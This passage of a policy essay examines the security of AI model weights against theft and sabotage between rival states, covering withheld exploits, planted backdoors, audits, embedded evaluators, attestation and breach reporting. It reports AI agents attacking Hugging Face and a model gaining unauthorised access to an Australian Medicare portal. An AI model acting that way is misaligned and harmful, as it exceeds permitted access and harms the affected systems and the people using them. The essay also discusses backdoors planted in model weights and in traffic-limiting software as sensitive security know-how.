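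Damaging property is easier to justify than killing. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong overall but owes the owner for the furniture. An observer that briefly disables an innocent holder's system to stop a mass killing could be in the same position, so it should say what it did and pay for the damage. The British ultimatum of 1940 offered compensation for the ships, though nobody could have compensated the dead. Covert sabotage makes compensation difficult because paying would reveal who caused the damage.

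The hiker also knows that the blizzard is real, whereas an observer usually has only an estimate of how likely a theft is. If no theft would have happened, the observer has harmed an innocent party for nothing. A 30 per cent chance of theft might justify cutting off a datacenter for an afternoon and fully compensating the holder. It would not justify killing fifty engineers unless the expected harm were enormous and the observer had already tried warning the holder, pursuing the thief and protecting its own people.

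## How sabotage and the threat of it affect the rival's security

An observer needs a way into a rival's network or power supply to cut off its datacenter for even an afternoon, and has to prepare one long before it knows whether it will strike. The observer therefore wants the rival's defences to keep out thieves but let in its own spies and saboteurs. If it tells the rival about a flaw, the rival can fix it, which makes theft harder but also removes the observer's access.

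*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises states to prepare more kinds of cyberattack on AI projects so that they don't have to bomb datacenters. They write that a state needs only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, to spy on most AI companies. The advice makes sense for a state that mainly fears the rival itself, but a state that fears theft of the rival's system also has to consider who else might learn of the flaw.

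### Keeping a software flaw secret

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had to make this choice about EternalBlue, its tool for breaking into Microsoft Windows computers. The agency used the tool for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. Some officials discussed whether the underlying flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. One former employee called the intelligence the tool brought in "unreal". Another said that if a target had turned the tool against the United States, the entire Department of Defense would have been vulnerable.

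Somebody then stole EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in August 2016, and it is unclear how the group got them. The NSA warned Microsoft about EternalBlue only after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in British hospitals, and demanded a ransom. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links Russia to NotPetya, another destructive attack that used EternalBlue.

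In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of EternalBlue to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because a thief can fire a missile only once, but anyone with a copy of EternalBlue could use it repeatedly on any computer whose owner had not updated it.

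Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, defended keeping some flaws secret, saying that disclosing all of them would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said the government reports about 90 per cent of the flaws it finds. The late warning also did some good, since people who installed Microsoft's patch were safe from WannaCry. It would help an AI developer less, because if a thief has already used the flaw to copy the weights, patching it will protect only the next model.

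Better defences against hackers would not have prevented every leak. In February 2026 an American court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. His employer was supposed to sell them only to the US government and certain allies, but the broker's clients include the Russian government.

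An iPhone flaw of the kind Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using may also pass from one attacker to another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 tools for breaking into iPhones running older software. Google saw parts of it in February 2025 in operations tied to a surveillance company's customer, then in a suspected Russian espionage campaign against Ukrainians. Nextgov reports that criminals later used it to steal cryptocurrency from Chinese speakers. Rocky Cole of the security firm iVerify thinks the kit probably came from the United States, but he calls this "certainly not a sure bet".

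These cases do not show how often secret flaws leak, because intelligence agencies do not announce the flaws they have kept secret. But even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose that keeping a flaw open raises the chance of a theft by one percentage point a year. In the earlier threshold example, the observer's expected loss from a stolen system is 300 (*q* = 0.3 times *L* = 1,000). Keeping the flaw open for five years therefore adds about 15 to the observer's expected loss, a quarter of the loss from the strike itself, even if the observer never strikes.

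The same flaw may also exist in the observer's own country. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier points out in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that many American national security and infrastructure systems contained the software that EternalBlue attacked. A flaw in Slack would expose any company in the observer's country that uses it.

### Planting a weakness

An observer that can't find a suitable flaw might try to create one, as the NSA allegedly did with Dual Elliptic Curve, an algorithm that generates random numbers for encrypting messages. Whoever chooses a fixed value in the algorithm can keep a matching secret that lets them predict the numbers and read the messages.

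Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added the algorithm to its NetScreen security devices in 2008. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon tied some contracts to its use, and Juniper went ahead despite some engineers' concerns. In 2012 intruders reached Juniper's source code and replaced the algorithm's fixed value with their own, which let them read some of the traffic that the devices encrypted. The output looked as random as before, so ordinary tests could not reveal the change. Juniper disclosed the problem only in December 2015.

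Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, reports that the intruders belonged to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed this. Reuters reports that Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism first created by the NSA.

It is uncertain whether the NSA could ever read the traffic from these devices. Juniper said it had generated its own fixed value, and no public evidence shows that anyone had the matching secret before 2012. Either way, the design helped the intruders, who needed to change little more than one value. Weakening a sound design would have taken larger changes, which Juniper's engineers might have noticed.

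An observer might plant something similar in the software that limits a developer's outgoing traffic, so that a certain code switches the limit off. A thief who found this could change the code. The observer might notice that its own code no longer worked and rightly suspect a theft, but it could hardly explain its suspicion to the holder without admitting that it had tampered with the software.

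Stricter rules might reduce the danger. *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a Reuters report that the NSA adopted new rules after Edward Snowden's leaks to make its back doors less likely to be exposed and compromised. The agency would not tell Senator Ron Wyden what the rules were. In 2018 it told his staff that it had a "lessons learned" report on the Juniper incident, but later it could not find the report. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the rules work.

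Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers could use planted weaknesses against thieves. A developer could announce that its weights contain backdoors, warning adversaries that using a stolen copy might expose them to attack. Making this claim as a bluff would take little effort. A real backdoor, however, would also be in the copies that the developer's customers use, and anyone who learned how to trigger it could use it against them.

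### When a strike causes a theft

Sabotage can also help a thief by disrupting the holder's security. After an attack, engineers would rush to restore backups and move the model to undamaged machines. To save time, they might lift the limits on outgoing network traffic or make extra copies without recording where they put them. Contractors would carry damaged disks out of the building. No public case shows a model stolen in this way, but organisations tend to lose track of equipment and data in such conditions.

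The risk depends on the method of sabotage. Cutting off a datacenter's power or cooling gives nobody direct access to the weights. Corrupting the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues also list as an option, requires access to them, and a tool that can alter the weights may well be able to copy them. An employee the observer blackmails into helping may later sell the same access to someone else.

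Hendrycks and his co-authors include stealing the weights on their ladder of sabotage, on the same rung as covert attacks that degrade training. A state that stole the weights would create a second copy for thieves to target, held by its own intelligence agency. The leak of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit suggests that such an agency may not keep the copy secure.

The threshold formula can include this effect. Let *d* be the amount by which the strike itself raises the chance of a harmful compromise. The observer's expected loss from striking is then *K* + (1 − *e*)·*p·q·L* + *d·q·L*, and striking is better than waiting when

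*p* > *K* / (*e·q·L*) + *d* / *e*.

In the earlier example, *q* was 0.3, *L* was 1,000, *e* was 0.7 and *K* was 60. If the strike adds five percentage points to the chance of theft, the observer loses another 15 on average. The threshold rises from 60/210, or about 29 per cent, to 75/210, or about 36 per cent.

The effect is larger for weak sabotage. The covert cyber operation in the earlier example removed only a fifth of the risk but had a cost of 15, which gave a threshold of 25 per cent. If it also adds five points to the chance of theft, the threshold doubles to 50 per cent. At a risk of 25 per cent, the operation would remove five points and add five, so the observer would bear the cost without reducing the overall risk. Low-cost sabotage is therefore much less attractive than it looks, unless the observer can be confident that it won't help a thief.

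### Dispersal and concealment

The threat of an attack can weaken a holder's security even if the attack never comes. Pakistan's fear that the United States would seize its nuclear weapons reportedly had this effect. In May 2011, American commandos flew deep into Pakistan undetected and killed Osama bin Laden. Afterwards, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Daily Kos (2011), General Khalid Kidwai, who was in charge of securing the arsenal, ordered his staff to move weapons components more often among the 15 or more sites that handled them, to keep them away from the Americans.

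To avoid attention, Pakistan reportedly moved nuclear material through ordinary traffic in civilian-style vehicles without noticeable defences. According to an Atlantic report quoted in Time, an unnamed senior US intelligence official said that some of these vehicles carried fully assembled weapons. An unescorted van is harder for an American satellite to spot than an armoured convoy, but easier for terrorists to rob if they learn its route.

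The United States was in much the same position toward Pakistan's nuclear weapons as an observer of a rival's AI system. Jeffrey Goldberg, who co-wrote the article, told NPR (2011) that Washington would rather have the weapons safe in Pakistan's hands, but that American planners had serious plans in case Pakistan seemed about to lose control of them. Pakistani officials did not believe that Washington wanted them to keep the weapons, even though it had helped pay for the weapons' security. They had some reason for doubt, since Goldberg thought any American president would be tempted to remove the weapons if it could be done without harmful consequences.

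The evidence for all this is one magazine investigation that relied heavily on unnamed sources. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, pointed out in a critical reply that Pakistan uses coded locks and requires two people to arm a weapon. Those measures would make a stolen warhead harder to use. Pakistan also had other reasons to move its weapons, including maintenance and, presumably, the danger of an Indian attack.

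An AI developer that feared sabotage could similarly spread its model over more datacenters and keep their locations secret. Unlike Pakistan moving a warhead, a developer that moves a model may leave a copy at the old site. Encrypted weights are safer in transit than a warhead in a van, because a thief who steals the disks also needs the key. But the machines that run the model have to decrypt the weights, so each new site gives a thief another chance to steal them.

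Suppose that each site carries an independent 2 per cent annual risk of theft. With two sites, the risk over five years is about 18 per cent, below the observer's original threshold of 29 per cent. If the holder responds to threats by spreading to six sites, the risk rises to about 45 per cent, and the observer would have created the danger it wanted to prevent. A strike on six sites is also less likely to succeed. If *e* falls by half, to 0.35, the threshold rises to 57 per cent. The observer still should not strike, and it is worse off than before it made the threat because theft is more likely.

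Fear of attack can improve security. A developer that worries about foreign saboteurs may vet its staff more carefully and fix its software faster, which would make theft harder too. But it is likely to distrust warnings from the country that threatens it, including true reports that thieves are in its network.

### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the conflict between access and security by asking for only moderate protection. They want developers to be able to keep out well-resourced terrorists and to stop employees who would release a model because they believe AI should be free. They call security against superpowers implausible because it could take years of extreme effort and American companies would lose much of their talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of them. The remaining staff would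 have to move to an isolated site.

They also think such measures would increase the risk of escalation under MAIM, because a rival that could no longer watch or quietly disrupt a project might turn to missiles. They consider theft by a superpower less dangerous than publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, because publication would give terrorists access to it.

This answer may satisfy an observer that mainly fears terrorists, but it does little for one that fears a hostile superpower. If India accepted an American system but feared that China would steal it, MAIM would leave that risk in place.

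Even if nobody leaves a weakness on purpose, defences can to some extent stop weaker attackers but not the strongest ones. On RAND's scale, a developer at SL3 could stop well-funded terrorists and insiders but still be vulnerable to a top state. If a superpower can nearly always find another way in, it has less reason to keep the flaws it discovers secret, though finding new ones will take time and money.

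This graded security is harder to maintain against attackers of middling skill. Hendrycks and his co-authors count small pariah states among the rogue actors who must not get dangerous AI. North Korea is the obvious example, and its hackers are far more capable than a terrorist group. A developer would have to keep them out while remaining open to American or Chinese spies, who may use many of the same methods. Leaks also give less skilled attackers access to advanced tools. The hackers behind WannaCry did not need the NSA's skill to find the Windows flaw, because the Shadow Brokers had published a tool that exploited it. AI models that are good at finding flaws could further narrow the gap between weaker and stronger attackers.

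Insiders are an even greater difficulty, because MAIM relies on "well-placed or extorted insiders" to sabotage AI projects but also calls for companies to set up programmes against insider threats. A company that limits access to the weights and watches for unusual copying will hinder both an idealist who wants to publish the model and an engineer whom a foreign government is blackmailing, and it cannot tell beforehand which of them it will catch.

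It may be easier to grade defences by what an attacker can do than by who the attacker is. A developer could make its weights very hard to copy but leave its datacenter's power and cooling exposed, so a rival could still interrupt the system. MAIM's proposals partly take this approach by including joint off-switches and agreements not to fortify datacenters against attack. But a power cut would not destroy the weights, so an observer could do little more with it than interrupt a theft or a hijacking. Actors other than superpowers could also cause one. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes attacks that could paralyse a datacenter for less than $20,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

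### The case for stronger protection

Hendrycks and his co-authors ask for much less security than Arnold, who wants the most dangerous models protected even against foreign intelligence services. Arnold compares the leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argues that companies alone cannot defend themselves against a determined state. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and require secrecy for the sensitive parts of intermediate ones. Developers of high-risk models would need government-audited datacenters, security clearances for staff, and continuous training against insider threats. Because secure datacenters take years to build and models improve within months, he wants the work to start now.

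His main concern is that China might steal American models and gain a monopoly on power, while an observer that accepts the holder worries about theft by a third party. Still, most of his measures would also help against terrorists and criminals. Stronger protection would be useful even if it could not stop every superpower. If only three governments could steal a model, instead of thirty governments and a dozen criminal groups, an observer would have far fewer thieves to fear and could concentrate on watching those three.

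Strict security would slow research on both safety and capability, because researchers would wait longer for permission to run experiments and fewer of them could work with the newest models. Arnold's proposal would also require many foreign engineers to obtain clearances that they might not get. Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that suddenly purging these engineers would do more harm than good, but a developer can restrict who may copy the weights without dismissing anyone.

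A lead that is impossible to steal might also encourage races and alarm rivals. *Hot Take*, a short online post, argues that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one. If theft were impossible, whoever first built AGI could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a strong incentive to race. The post acknowledges that this reasoning fits the evidence poorly, since investors were putting billions into OpenAI when states could almost certainly steal its models. It also acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly fear misuse.

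*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that closing off theft could also make a rival more likely to attack if it had counted on stealing the model. An observer that accepts the holder should be less alarmed, because it never planned to keep up by stealing. But its acceptance may depend on being able to see what the holder is doing, or to interrupt it in an emergency. If better security removes both abilities, the observer will have less to fear from thieves but will depend more on the holder's good intentions.

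## How a developer can prove that its system is secure

Every AI developer will claim that its security is good, even a careless one that lets engineers keep model weights on their laptops. A government that fears theft of a rival's system therefore learns almost nothing from the claim. To reassure the government, the developer needs evidence that a careless developer could not easily imitate, and it must present that evidence without revealing how to steal or sabotage the system.

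### Signals that a careless developer would not copy

States have a similar problem when they want rivals to believe a threat or a promise, because a state that is bluffing would say the same thing. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually through the anger of voters at home. In his model, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that real crises don't always follow this logic.

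Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of cost. The sender must pay the first kind later whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. It pays the second kind now but can recover it by keeping its word. In his experiments, most kinds of cost made a signal more credible only when they were large, but recoverable costs did so even when they were small.

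A developer that wants to prove its security could use several signals:

- *Spending* is easy to announce, but a rich and careless company can afford it too. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Little of that need go on protecting weights.
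- *Slower research* should be more persuasive, because speed is what a careless developer is least willing to give up. But outsiders may not be able to tell a delay for security from a training run that failed.
- *Staff limits*, such as letting only a few people near the weights, impose a cost every day. A careless developer could adopt them for an inspection and drop them afterwards.
- *Public commitments with penalties* tie the developer's hands. It could promise its customers a large payment if anyone steals the weights, for example. The weakness is that a developer that never notices a theft never pays.
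- *Outside testing* exposes the developer to failure, which a careless one has more reason to fear.

A developer may not know whether intruders can get into its network, whereas the leaders Fearon describes know whether they are willing to fight. A sincere but incompetent company might spend money on security, slow its research and sign a penalty clause, and still have its model weights stolen. Only testing gives both the developer and the observer new information about how well the defences work.

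Publishing failures can help a test separate careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a developer gains 100 by passing, loses 200 if a failure is published, and loses 10 by taking the test, whatever the result. A careful developer that passes nine times in ten gains 60 on average. A careless one that passes four times in ten loses 90 on average, so it doesn't take the test. If developers can keep failures secret, the careless one gains 30 on average and takes the test too. With three independent tries, it has a 78 per cent chance of passing at least once.

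A developer could also deposit money with a neutral body and get it back if hired attackers fail to reach the weights. Quek found this kind of recoverable cost persuasive even in small amounts, though he tested it on threats and promises between states, not on computer security.

### When the evidence helps an attacker

Evidence that reassures a rival may also show it where to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this dilemma explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though inspections could expose cheating. In its model, inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their state would rather attack using what they learned. No agreement is possible if one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow. If inspections could expose cheating but revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would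 always be possible, even with imperfect inspections.

A developer that turns inspectors away may be hiding bad security or protecting good security. Iraq shows how outsiders can mistake one motive for the other. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

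Inspection is more dangerous for a developer with weak defences. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that its safety depended on other countries not knowing. A developer with serious flaws in its network has the same reason to refuse inspection, even if it is working to fix them.

The dilemma is probably worse for AI security than for most weapons. An inspector can count missiles without learning when the guards change shifts. But to judge whether a thief could take an AI system's weights, an inspector needs to know where they are stored, who can read them and what would set off an alarm. The same information would help a thief, who could steal it from the government that received it.

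Some evidence is less sensitive, because some defences still work when the attacker knows about them. If hardware lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the datacenter, copying two terabytes takes at least 200 days, even for a thief who has read the specifications. A decoy server, by contrast, is useless once thieves know it is a decoy. A developer can therefore reveal defences like the data limit and keep those like the decoy secret.

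The dilemma is hardest to escape when the developer's security depends on secrecy, when military work happens in the same building, or when the observer has the means to strike and is tempted to use them. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that monitoring AI would expose both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce common standards, including safety protocols and hardware that distinguishes military from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government customers and to avoid being shut out of markets. A cartel could also require good security, and a developer that falsely claimed to have it would risk exclusion.

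Limiting what inspectors see can also help. In the early 1980s, during negotiations with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The later treaty was possible partly because American negotiators had found a way to monitor a missile factory with a sensor. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

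An intermediary can do the same job if it sees everything and tells each side only whether the other is complying. Both sides must trust it to be honest and keep secrets, and one side's spies may infiltrate it, as Iraq found.

### Independent audits

An audit covers only the days of the visit. It also needs a standard to measure the developer against, and the standards for AI security are still incomplete. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for the most demanding simulated attacks second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, which they disclose. The need for better protocols seems real, but a seller of audits would also be expected to recommend them.

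In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large American technology companies promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that it is unclear who should pay the auditors, how much access they will have and whom they will report to.

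An auditor that depends on a developer for other contracts may be reluctant to fail it. Anthropic pays the first evaluator it named, Accenture, for its work, and the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them.

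The European Union can demand evidence instead of waiting for a developer to offer it. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the machines they run on. The European Commission can request information about this protection and fine a company that answers falsely, which makes a false answer riskier for the company than a false press release. But the Commission has to keep much of what it learns confidential, so its requests can reassure European governments more easily than the Chinese government. A collection of several developers' security plans would also attract spies.

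A foreign rival would probably give an ordinary commercial audit little weight, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Beijing might still take note of a bad report on an American company, since neither the company nor the auditor would have wanted to publish one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic makes much the same case for intermediaries as Coe and Vaynman do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it writes that it cannot publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions.

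The outsiders with the most access are six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
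- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.
- METR, alone in the top tier, also has access like an employee's.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits.

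The right to publish makes METR's favourable findings more credible, because it could have published unfavourable ones. METR did not have that right when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers could allow for it.

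OpenAI's programme is more limited. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR and Apollo Research will study topics such as model monitoring and whether models covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo's six evaluators will stay for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

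Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If staff who are not on an approved list approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The pledge did constrain Altman a little, since critics could compare the programme with it, but so far the consequence of falling short seems to have been some bad publicity.

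UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. This rule is sensible, but Apollo will find it hard to check whether OpenAI follows it. OpenAI can also limit how much evidence Apollo publishes. But Apollo has kept the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the pilot. Readers can then at least learn that there was something Apollo could not examine.

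Protecting secrets and allowing scrutiny can conflict in other ways. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Enforcing rules on secrets might reassure an observer who fears theft, but if employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, as Balesni says some are, the evaluators are less likely to hear about bad security.

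The greater limitation for an observer who fears theft is that these programmes mostly examine other dangers. The four teams at OpenAI are there to study how its models behave and how well the company monitors them, and nobody has asked them to find out whether a foreign spy could copy the weights. METR's remit at Anthropic includes incidents and safety practices, so it could report on a breach, but it does not specialise in breaking into secure systems.

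Embedded evaluation could be extended to security. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model isn't enough, because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. This applies even more to theft, since testing the model can't show who is able to copy it. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators check a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report whether they hold. A developer could claim, for example, that no single employee can copy the weights. Evaluators could test this over several months, which would make it harder for the developer to pass by behaving well only briefly.

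Such evaluators would be most convincing to governments that already trust their organisations. A Chinese official might suspect that American spies had joined an American nonprofit, or that the nonprofit would keep quiet about a weakness that American intelligence wanted to hide. Beijing would find an evaluator from a third country more credible, but the developer would find one less welcome. Giving evaluators company laptops also increases the number of people a thief could target.

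### A neutral test that reports only a result

A stricter version of the missile sensor would be a test that produces a single answer. Developers could store a dummy file as large as the model and protected in the same way. A neutral body would hire skilled attackers to try to copy the file, and tell other governments only whether the attackers succeeded. No such body appears to exist for AI developers, so this proposal is based on an analogy with arms control.

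Passing a test would show only that particular attackers had failed in a particular period. Attackers who succeed in one attempt out of five will fail a single test 80 per cent of the time. A developer would have to pass 14 independent tests in a row before an observer could rule out a success rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate of 3 per cent, it would have to pass 99. The tests can therefore expose bad security fairly quickly, but they cannot prove that a developer would withstand repeated attempts by a leading state. The neutral body would also struggle to hire people as skilled as that state's best hackers, because most of them are already employed.

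Publishing a failure could be dangerous, because thieves would learn that the weights can be stolen and a nervous observer would have a reason to strike at once. The neutral body could first give the developer, say, three months to fix the flaw and then test again. But if everyone knows that results are due in March and one developer's result does not appear, other governments will assume that it failed. Random testing dates would hide the delay, though the observer would then go longer without news.

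A foreign rival is more likely to believe such a test than a commercial audit if the rival helped choose the testers and can watch the body's procedures. The rival must also believe that the dummy file had the same protection as the real one. A dishonest developer could put the dummy in its best vault and leave the model in an ordinary server room. To prevent this, the testers could choose at random which of several protected files to attack, without knowing which was the model. The developer would have to accept some risk that the hired attackers would take its real weights.

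### Hardware that vouches for the weights

Modern chips can provide evidence of what software a machine has loaded, without an inspector in the building, through *remote attestation*. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key. Someone far away can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. The developer can also encrypt the weights so that only machines that pass this check receive the decryption key.

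The check shows that a genuine chip is running approved software. It can also roughly locate the chip, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a challenge within four milliseconds, it is at most about 600 kilometres away. That would be enough to show that a machine is in one country rather than on another continent, while revealing little that would help a rival bomb it.

Attestation cannot show that no other copy exists. An engineer may have saved the weights on a disk before anyone encrypted them, and attestation would not detect that copy. The best remedy would be to attest every machine from the start of training, so that the weights never exist unencrypted outside approved hardware. Even then, attestation covers only the participating machines, and a skilled attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. The technology is also unfinished,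 since someone still has to design and build the tamper-resistant module for weights that *AI Security Priorities* recommends.

A rival might not believe the result, mainly because it has to trust the chips' manufacturer. If an American company makes the chips and keeps the records of their keys, the Chinese government has to trust that company and the American agencies that might put pressure on it. The American government would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Each side could require two chips from different countries to sign every report, so that a false report would need both manufacturers to cheat or make the same mistake. But each side would then have to allow a rival's chip into its datacenter, where the chip might be used to spy.

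### Prompt notice of a breach

A developer can also provide evidence about its security by quickly reporting a breach that outsiders would not have discovered. The report shows that the developer can detect intruders and is willing to admit a breach. A careless developer cannot easily do the same, because it has to notice the breach first. The breach is still evidence of weakness, so the observer has to weigh that against what the report shows.

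Admissions also harm the developer that makes them, which makes them more believable. ITPro reports that OpenAI faced a lawsuit from California after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a developer that expects to be sued over what it discloses has a reason to disclose less.

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro counts the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases of model misalignment that came to light after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It took at least a month to discover the access, which is evidence about its ability to detect problems. It then took another ten to forty days to tell the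 government, which is evidence about its willingness to report them, although it may have needed some of that time to check the facts.

The Medicare case suggests how long a foreign government might wait for news that an AI system had been stolen or hijacked, although the case was not a theft and no outsider had taken control of OpenAI's system. Australia was the victim and is a close American ally, so a rival that only feared a model had been stolen could expect to hear later than Australia did, or not at all.

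In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Washington could use it to warn Beijing that someone had stolen an American model, and Beijing could use it to ask about a suspicious report before acting on it. But Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe what Washington said, and Washington can report only what its companies have told it. A law requiring companies to report a suspected theft to the government within, say, 24 hours, with heavy fines for delay, would make the channel more useful and give companies less freedom to keep a theft quiet.

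The threat of a strike discourages disclosure, because a developer that expects an attack as soon as it admits to an intrusion will be tempted to say nothing until it has finished its own investigation. An observer that wants early warnings could promise not to strike a developer that reports a breach promptly and cooperates. The observer would give up little by promising this if the stolen copy had already left the developer's network. If the copying were still under way, the observer would give up a chance to interrupt it, but the developer, once it knew, could cut the connection faster than any foreign government could.

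## Helping a rival secure its system

An observer that finds a rival's system poorly protected could help to secure it with warnings, advice, equipment or money. The United States has helped countries it distrusted to secure their nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

### Everyone depends on the weakest holder

If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, a rising sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls this the weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets only the smallest amount of protection that anyone provides.

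AI security depends partly on the least secure developer, because a thief who wants a dangerous model needs to rob only one of the developers that have one. Suppose four developers each have a 2 per cent annual risk of theft and a fifth has a 10 per cent risk. The chance that a thief gets at least one model within five years is 61 per cent. Halving the risk at all four safer developers lowers that chance to 52 per cent, while halving only the fifth developer's risk lowers it to 48 per cent.

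Hirshleifer found that people underprovide protection less under this weakest-link rule than when everyone's contributions add up, because a neighbour's higher dyke can't make up for their own low one. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly supported the theory. But Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the rule to computer security and finds that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of security for everyone. In AI, that party could be a developer whose stolen model would mostly harm foreigners.

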